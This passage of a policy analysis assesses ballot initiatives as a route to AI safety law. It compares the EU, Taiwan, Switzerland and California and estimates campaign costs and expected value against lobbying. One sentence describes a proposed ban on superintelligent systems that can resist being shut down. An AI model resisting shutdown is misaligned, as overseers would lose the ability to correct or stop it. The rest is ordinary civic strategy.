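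In October 2026 the European Commission registered an initiative on AI governance. Its organizers want a new ".IA" internet domain, which the EU would negotiate with the bodies that run the domain name system. They also want a framework for "high-trust digital spaces" and places to test ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens push for sovereign AI governance with proposed “.IA” digital domain*. These aims would do little to limit dangerous models. By October 15 the initiative had 1,206 signatures, or about 130 a day since registration. It would need about 2,700 a day to reach a million in a year.

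Two other registered initiatives relate to AI. One, from July 2026, proposes an unconditional basic income because AI and robots could reduce the number of jobs. Two earlier basic income initiatives each collected fewer than 300,000 signatures. The other AI-related initiative would keep online age checks voluntary, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts online age-check bid, but rejects immigration freeze as discriminatory*. That initiative had 56,823 signatures by mid-October, about 47 times as many as the AI governance initiative. It could conflict with laws like California's SB 1119, which rely on age checks to protect children from chatbots.

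Two stricter proposals do not appear on the list of registered initiatives. In *Artificial Intelligence Responsibility act*, posted on the EU's official discussion forum in 2025, an anonymous ECI Forum User suggested a legal cap to keep the most powerful AI from "recursive, uncontrolled learning." Ballarin's *Reclaim the Future* proposed public, nonprofit AI and a fund for displaced workers.

### Taiwan's turnout rule

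In Taiwan, a sponsor needs about 2,000 signatures to propose a question and then about 290,000 to put it to a vote. Questions may not concern budgets or taxes. If voters approve the principles of a new law, the government must send a bill to the legislature within three months. Taiwan bars foreign donations to referendum campaigns.

The hardest condition for passing a referendum in Taiwan is that at least a quarter of all eligible voters, or about 5 million people, must vote yes. A reform lowered the thresholds in 2017, and the next year voters approved seven of ten questions on the same day as local elections. The legislature then moved referendums to a separate date, and all four questions failed in 2021.

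In August 2025, a proposal to restart a nuclear plant failed under the turnout rule despite winning nearly three quarters of the vote, with about 4.3 million people in favor and 1.5 million against. Legislators have since argued over returning referendums to election days, which would make the threshold much easier to reach. When a referendum is held on a separate date, opponents of an AI measure could do better by persuading people to stay home than by arguing against it.

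### Other countries

Uruguay is the only Latin American country that regularly uses initiatives, according to Rethink Priorities. Citizens there can propose constitutional amendments with signatures from a tenth of the electorate. Italians can petition for a referendum only to repeal a law, and the result counts only if half the electorate votes. New Zealand allows citizens' initiatives on any subject, but the government can ignore the result.

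The United Kingdom has no initiative process, because Parliament is sovereign and a national referendum happens only when Parliament passes a law to hold one. A petition with 100,000 signatures can lead to a parliamentary debate. China's constitution provides for neither initiatives nor national referendums, and the Communist Party controls lawmaking. Chinese citizens can comment on draft laws but cannot force a vote. The lack of initiatives in both countries matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and most of the leading developers outside the United States are Chinese.

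### What a vote abroad could do for AI rules

The largest American developers have offices in Zurich, but they make their main decisions elsewhere. Switzerland could still set conditions for selling AI models to its 9 million residents, about twice Oregon's population. A developer might comply, or it might withhold its newest models from the country. It would be much less likely to leave the EU, which has about 450 million people, but the EU already regulates the most capable models through the AI Act. A European initiative could ask the Commission to strengthen those rules but could not require it to.

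Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a referendum there on electricity or chip exports could affect AI development everywhere. But it would be very unlikely to pass, because it would threaten the country's most important industry.

A donor's best option among these systems is probably a Swiss initiative that aims for a counter-proposal. The signature requirement is low, parliament has a recognized way to respond, and Fluri has already used the process successfully. The donor would need Swiss partners and Swiss money, and would have to accept a law that is weaker than the one proposed and takes several years to pass.

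A national vote could also draw attention abroad, but that attention may not lead to laws. In 2016 the Swiss voted on an unconditional basic income, which its supporters defended partly as a response to automation. The vote made news around the world, but only 23 percent voted yes. If an AI safety initiative lost by a similar margin, companies could cite the result in later campaigns.

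## What a full campaign costs and how to estimate its value

An AI safety measure on California's November 2028 ballot would probably cost its sponsors between $30 million and $270 million. The signature drive costs roughly the same in any campaign, but the advertising a sponsor needs depends on how strongly AI companies oppose the measure.

### Three budgets

The totals below come from what real California campaigns spent, and the division between items is an estimate.

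| Item (millions of dollars) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, polling and drafting | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Signatures | 15 | 19 | 22 |
| Staff and offices | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Television, digital advertising and mail | 9 | 45 | 205 |
| Lawyers, before and after the vote | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Reserve | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 30 | 80 | 270 |

The low case is based on Proposition 12, the 2018 farm animal measure. Its supporters spent about $11 million on everything except signatures, or roughly $15 million in 2028 prices. A 2028 signature drive would add another $15 million, for a total of about $30 million. Spending at that level was enough in 2018 because opponents spent only $0.4 million. The union behind the billionaire tax raised a similar amount, $33 million, and lost to opponents who outspent it ten to one.

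The middle case uses the $80 million that unions spent in 2026 to save Proposition 3, the extension of a tax on high incomes. The high case uses the $203 million that sponsors of Proposition 22 spent in 2020, or about $270 million in 2028 prices.

The campaign against California's billionaire tax was spending $1 million a day in the weeks before the election, according to KTVU's *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box*. At that rate, the low budget would pay for nine days of advertising and the middle budget for about six weeks.

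Legal costs can continue long after the campaign ends. A suit by Missouri and other states over California's egg rules ended only in January 2019, more than ten years after voters approved Proposition 2. A sponsor should keep some legal money in a separate fund, because the campaign committee may close before the lawsuits end.

### What technology companies paid for Proposition 22

In 2019 California passed AB 5, which would have forced Uber, Lyft and DoorDash to treat their drivers as employees. The companies responded with an initiative. California Secretary of State records show that each gave $30 million in the last days of October 2019, a year before the vote. Supporters eventually raised $202.9 million and opponents $19.7 million, according to Ballotpedia's *California voters approve Prop 22, define rideshare drivers as independent contractors* (2020).

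The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that a Berkeley poll six weeks before the election found 39 percent of likely voters in favor of the measure and 25 percent undecided. The measure won with about 58 percent. Supporters already led by about 52 to 48 among voters who had made up their minds, so the spending accounts for less than the full rise from 39 to 58 percent. Still, most California initiatives lose support during the campaign, and this one gained.

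Shares in Uber and Lyft rose 11 to 13 percent before the market opened the morning after the vote, according to PBS. Uber was worth roughly $60 billion, so its gain alone was about thirty times the cost of the whole campaign, although other election news also moved technology shares that day. Ballotpedia's *California App Based Drivers Regulations Initiative (2020)* quotes two critics, Meredith Whittaker and Veena Dubal, who argued that $200 million was far less than the companies would have paid over time in decent wages.

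AI companies could afford much more. Anthropic's valuation briefly reached $2 trillion in November 2026, according to *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* (Walters, 2026), and $270 million is less than 0.02 percent of that. AI investors have also shown that they will spend on politics. *Data centres to deepfakes* (Birnbaum and Allison) reported that venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman led a group that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections to support candidates who favor looser regulation.

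How much AI developers would spend against an initiative probably depends on what it demands. AB 5 threatened the way Uber and Lyft made money, while a duty to test models and publish the results would add a cost that a large developer could easily absorb. A pause on training larger models would be much closer to AB 5.

### The Rethink Priorities study

In January 2020 Peter Hurford and Jason Schukraft published a study for Rethink Priorities on whether effective altruists should use initiatives. They reviewed the academic literature and compiled data from Ballotpedia. They did not estimate cost-effectiveness, and said they could not yet tell how far the movement should pursue initiatives. Their figures are still useful for planning:

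- Supporters of the typical (median) state initiative that qualified in 2018 raised $3.8 million, and the average was $7.6 million.
- Supporters of a Florida amendment restoring voting rights to people with felony convictions spent $23 million, although no committee formally opposed it.
- Supporters of a carbon tax in Washington state raised $16 million in 2018. Opponents spent $31.5 million, and the measure lost 57 to 43.
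- Between 2008 and 2018, states certified 403 initiatives, and people filed 97 lawsuits over ballot wording. In 27 of those cases the sponsors ended up with wording they didn't want, and in five they lost their place on the ballot.
- Legislatures repealed or changed 11 of the 97 initiatives that voters approved between 2010 and 2018 against their sponsors' wishes.

The main reservation in the study was about what happens after the vote. A defeat can reveal that a policy lacks support, discourage the people behind it and embolden opponents. Hurford and Schukraft thought a movement that has been winning might lose more from one defeat than it would gain from another victory. Even a victory can provoke an industry into spending much more next time.

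Hurford later reviewed the study and concluded that it did not have the impact he expected. He had also become more wary of initiatives that lacked strong coordination within the movement, because a badly planned one can do harm or crowd out a better one. Jonas Vollmer, who organized the Zurich aid initiative, withdrew his claim that its publicity alone would have made it worthwhile.

In 2023 Rethink Priorities published a report by Laura Muresianu that estimated the cost-effectiveness of Proposition 12 and three other farm animal initiatives. All four had passed, so the results can't show what a donor should expect from a measure that might fail.

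### How often initiatives qualify and pass

The California Secretary of State's *Initiative Totals by Summary Year* gives counts of initiatives by the year each received its official title.

| Period | Titled | Qualified or eligible | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 to 2024 | 2,148 | 406 | 141 | 256 |
| 2015 to 2024 | 299 | 44 | 18 | 20 |

In the last decade, about 15 percent of titled initiatives qualified for the ballot. Sponsors withdrew or courts removed six of these, and voters approved 47 percent of the remaining 38. That pass rate is well above the long-run 35 percent, but 38 measures is a small sample.

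For a well-funded AI measure, the qualification rate is too low, because a sponsor with $20 million will almost certainly qualify. The pass rate could be too high, because it includes measures that no rich industry opposed. Californians approved 58 percent of all 1,306 measures between 1910 and 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Californians decided on 1,306 ballot measures between 1910 and 2024* (2025), but that figure includes the legislature's own proposals, which are more likely to pass.

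### What a 68 percent poll is worth

In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban "superintelligent" systems that surpass human abilities and can resist being shut down. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68 percent of respondents supported it and 25 percent opposed it. Among Republicans, 63 percent supported it.

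Support would probably fall during a campaign. California initiatives whose supporters were outspent lost an average of 11 points between the first poll and the election. A drop of that size would leave 57 percent support, enough to win comfortably. But some initiatives lose far more, as California's 2012 measure on labeling genetically modified food did.

Only 7 percent of respondents had no opinion on a bill that was about a week old, so many respondents probably didn't hold their views strongly. The results also came out the day after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A sponsor can't count on similar news in autumn 2028.

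Opponents of a state law could argue that developers would move to Texas and California would lose their taxes. That argument could work, because the *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found that most Californians think AI matters to the state's economic growth, even though majorities would put safety ahead of innovation. Opponents could also quote Gabe Petek, the legislature's budget analyst, in their advertisements, since he has warned of severe shortfalls if the AI boom ends in a bust.

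Other polls measure something broader. In an NBC poll that Walters cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote in 2026. That group would include people who worry about electricity bills but have no view on safety tests.

A sponsor running a poll should ask the question, present the strongest arguments on both sides, and then ask it again, because the second answer is a better guide to how people will vote.

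### Calculating the expected value

A donor can combine these chances in one formula:

Value = q × d × L + q × (1 − d) × [p × s × V − (1 − p) × H]

Here q is the chance that the measure qualifies, d the chance that its sponsor then trades it for a law, and L the value of that law. If there is no deal, p is the chance that voters approve the measure and s the chance that it survives in court. V is the value of the measure if it takes full effect, and H is the harm of a public defeat. Setting V at 100 makes the result a percentage of the measure's full value.

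The inputs in this estimate are illustrative. If the measure goes to a vote, it is worth 0.35 × 0.7 × 100 = 24.5, minus 0.65 × 15 = 9.75 for the risk of defeat, which leaves 14.75. The possible deal adds 0.8 × 0.3 × 40 = 9.6, and the possible vote adds 0.8 × 0.7 × 14.75 ≈ 8.3. The attempt is therefore worth about 18, a little less than a fifth of the value of the law, and more than half of that comes from the deal.

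| Input | Base | Low and high values tried | Result at low value | Result at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of qualifying (q) | 80% | 50%, 95% | 11 | 21 |
| Chance of a deal (d) | 30% | 10%, 50% | 14 | 22 |
| Value of the deal (L) | 40 | 20, 60 | 13 | 23 |
| Chance of passing (p) | 35% | 15%, 55% | 8 | 27 |
| Chance of surviving court (s) | 70% | 40%, 90% | 12 | 22 |
| Harm of defeat (H) | 15 | 0, 30 | 23 | 12 |

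The chance of passing affects the result most, and by more than the table shows, because opponents have less reason to bargain over a measure that will probably lose. If the chance of passing falls to 15 percent, the chance of a deal to 10 percent and the value of the deal to 20, the result is almost zero. If the three figures rise to 55 percent, 50 percent and 60, the result is 37. A poll costing less than $100,000 could show which case is closer to the truth before a sponsor spends $19 million on signatures.

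The harm of defeat is harder to estimate. Proposition 40's backers lost and now face Proposition 42, which only another vote can undo. But Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who had opposed the billionaire tax, said its level of support sent "a clear signal" that Californians think some people don't pay their fair share (WFTV, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*). A narrow loss may do little harm, but a loss by two to one could do a lot.

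The value of the law itself is the most uncertain input, and polls can't measure it. In 1982, voters in Alaska, California, Oregon and Wisconsin approved measures urging the federal government to negotiate a freeze on nuclear weapons. Hurford and Schukraft found no sign that any of them had much effect. An AI measure that only urged action would probably have no more effect.

### Whether November 2028 is too late

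The next regular vote on California initiatives is in November 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months before that. If it succeeds, by the time people voted on an initiative written in 2027, AI systems would already be doing much of the research it was meant to govern. Lawsuits or slow rulemaking could then delay enforcement for years.

OpenAI could miss its target, but a donor who takes short timelines seriously should assign less value to a law that arrives in 2029. If the law and the deal are each worth half as much while the harm of defeat stays the same, the result in the example falls from 18 to about 6.

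### Lobbying for a bill instead

With the middle budget, a sponsor would spend about $25 million before the June 2028 withdrawal deadline and another $55 million after it if the measure went to a vote. The expected cost is $25 million + 0.56 × $55 million, or about $56 million, for a result of 18. A group that spent $10 million lobbying for a bill worth half as much as the initiative would get the same value per dollar if its work raised the bill's chance of becoming law by about 6 percentage points. A group with good contacts in Sacramento might manage that, but nobody has measured the effect of such lobbying well enough to be sure.

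The case for lobbying has become stronger since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend safety rules, including outside evaluations and emergency shutdown switches, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026). He has since said he is willing to call a special legislative session on AI. Becerra has promised "firm guardrails" but hasn't committed to Newsom's proposals, so advocates still have something to lobby for. A bill signed in the autumn of 2027 could take effect in January 2028, before OpenAI's target date, and legislators could correct it the following year.

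Donors can also try to change who writes the laws. In the 2026 election, effective altruist leaders most wanted to send Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, to Congress, according to Astral Codex Ten's *My California Ballot, 2026* (2026).

Supporters of initiatives reply that legislators have limited time and that new groups lack the contacts established lobbies have built over decades. Hurford and Schukraft made this argument and added that lobbying can continue indefinitely, while an initiative has a fixed end date. The AI industry can also outspend donors in Sacramento. In 2024 and 2025, advocates persuaded the legislature to pass bills that the governor then vetoed.

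Lobbying looks like the better first use of the money while a new governor's position is unsettled, but a sponsor doesn't have to choose between lobbying and an initiative in early 2027. An initiative filed in mid-August 2027 would receive its official title by about mid-October, just as the governor finishes deciding on that year's bills. If the governor signs an acceptable bill, the sponsor can drop the petition, having spent perhaps $2 million on drafting and polling. If the governor vetoes it, the sponsor can start collecting signatures at once, though with more competition and at a higher cost than in spring 2027.
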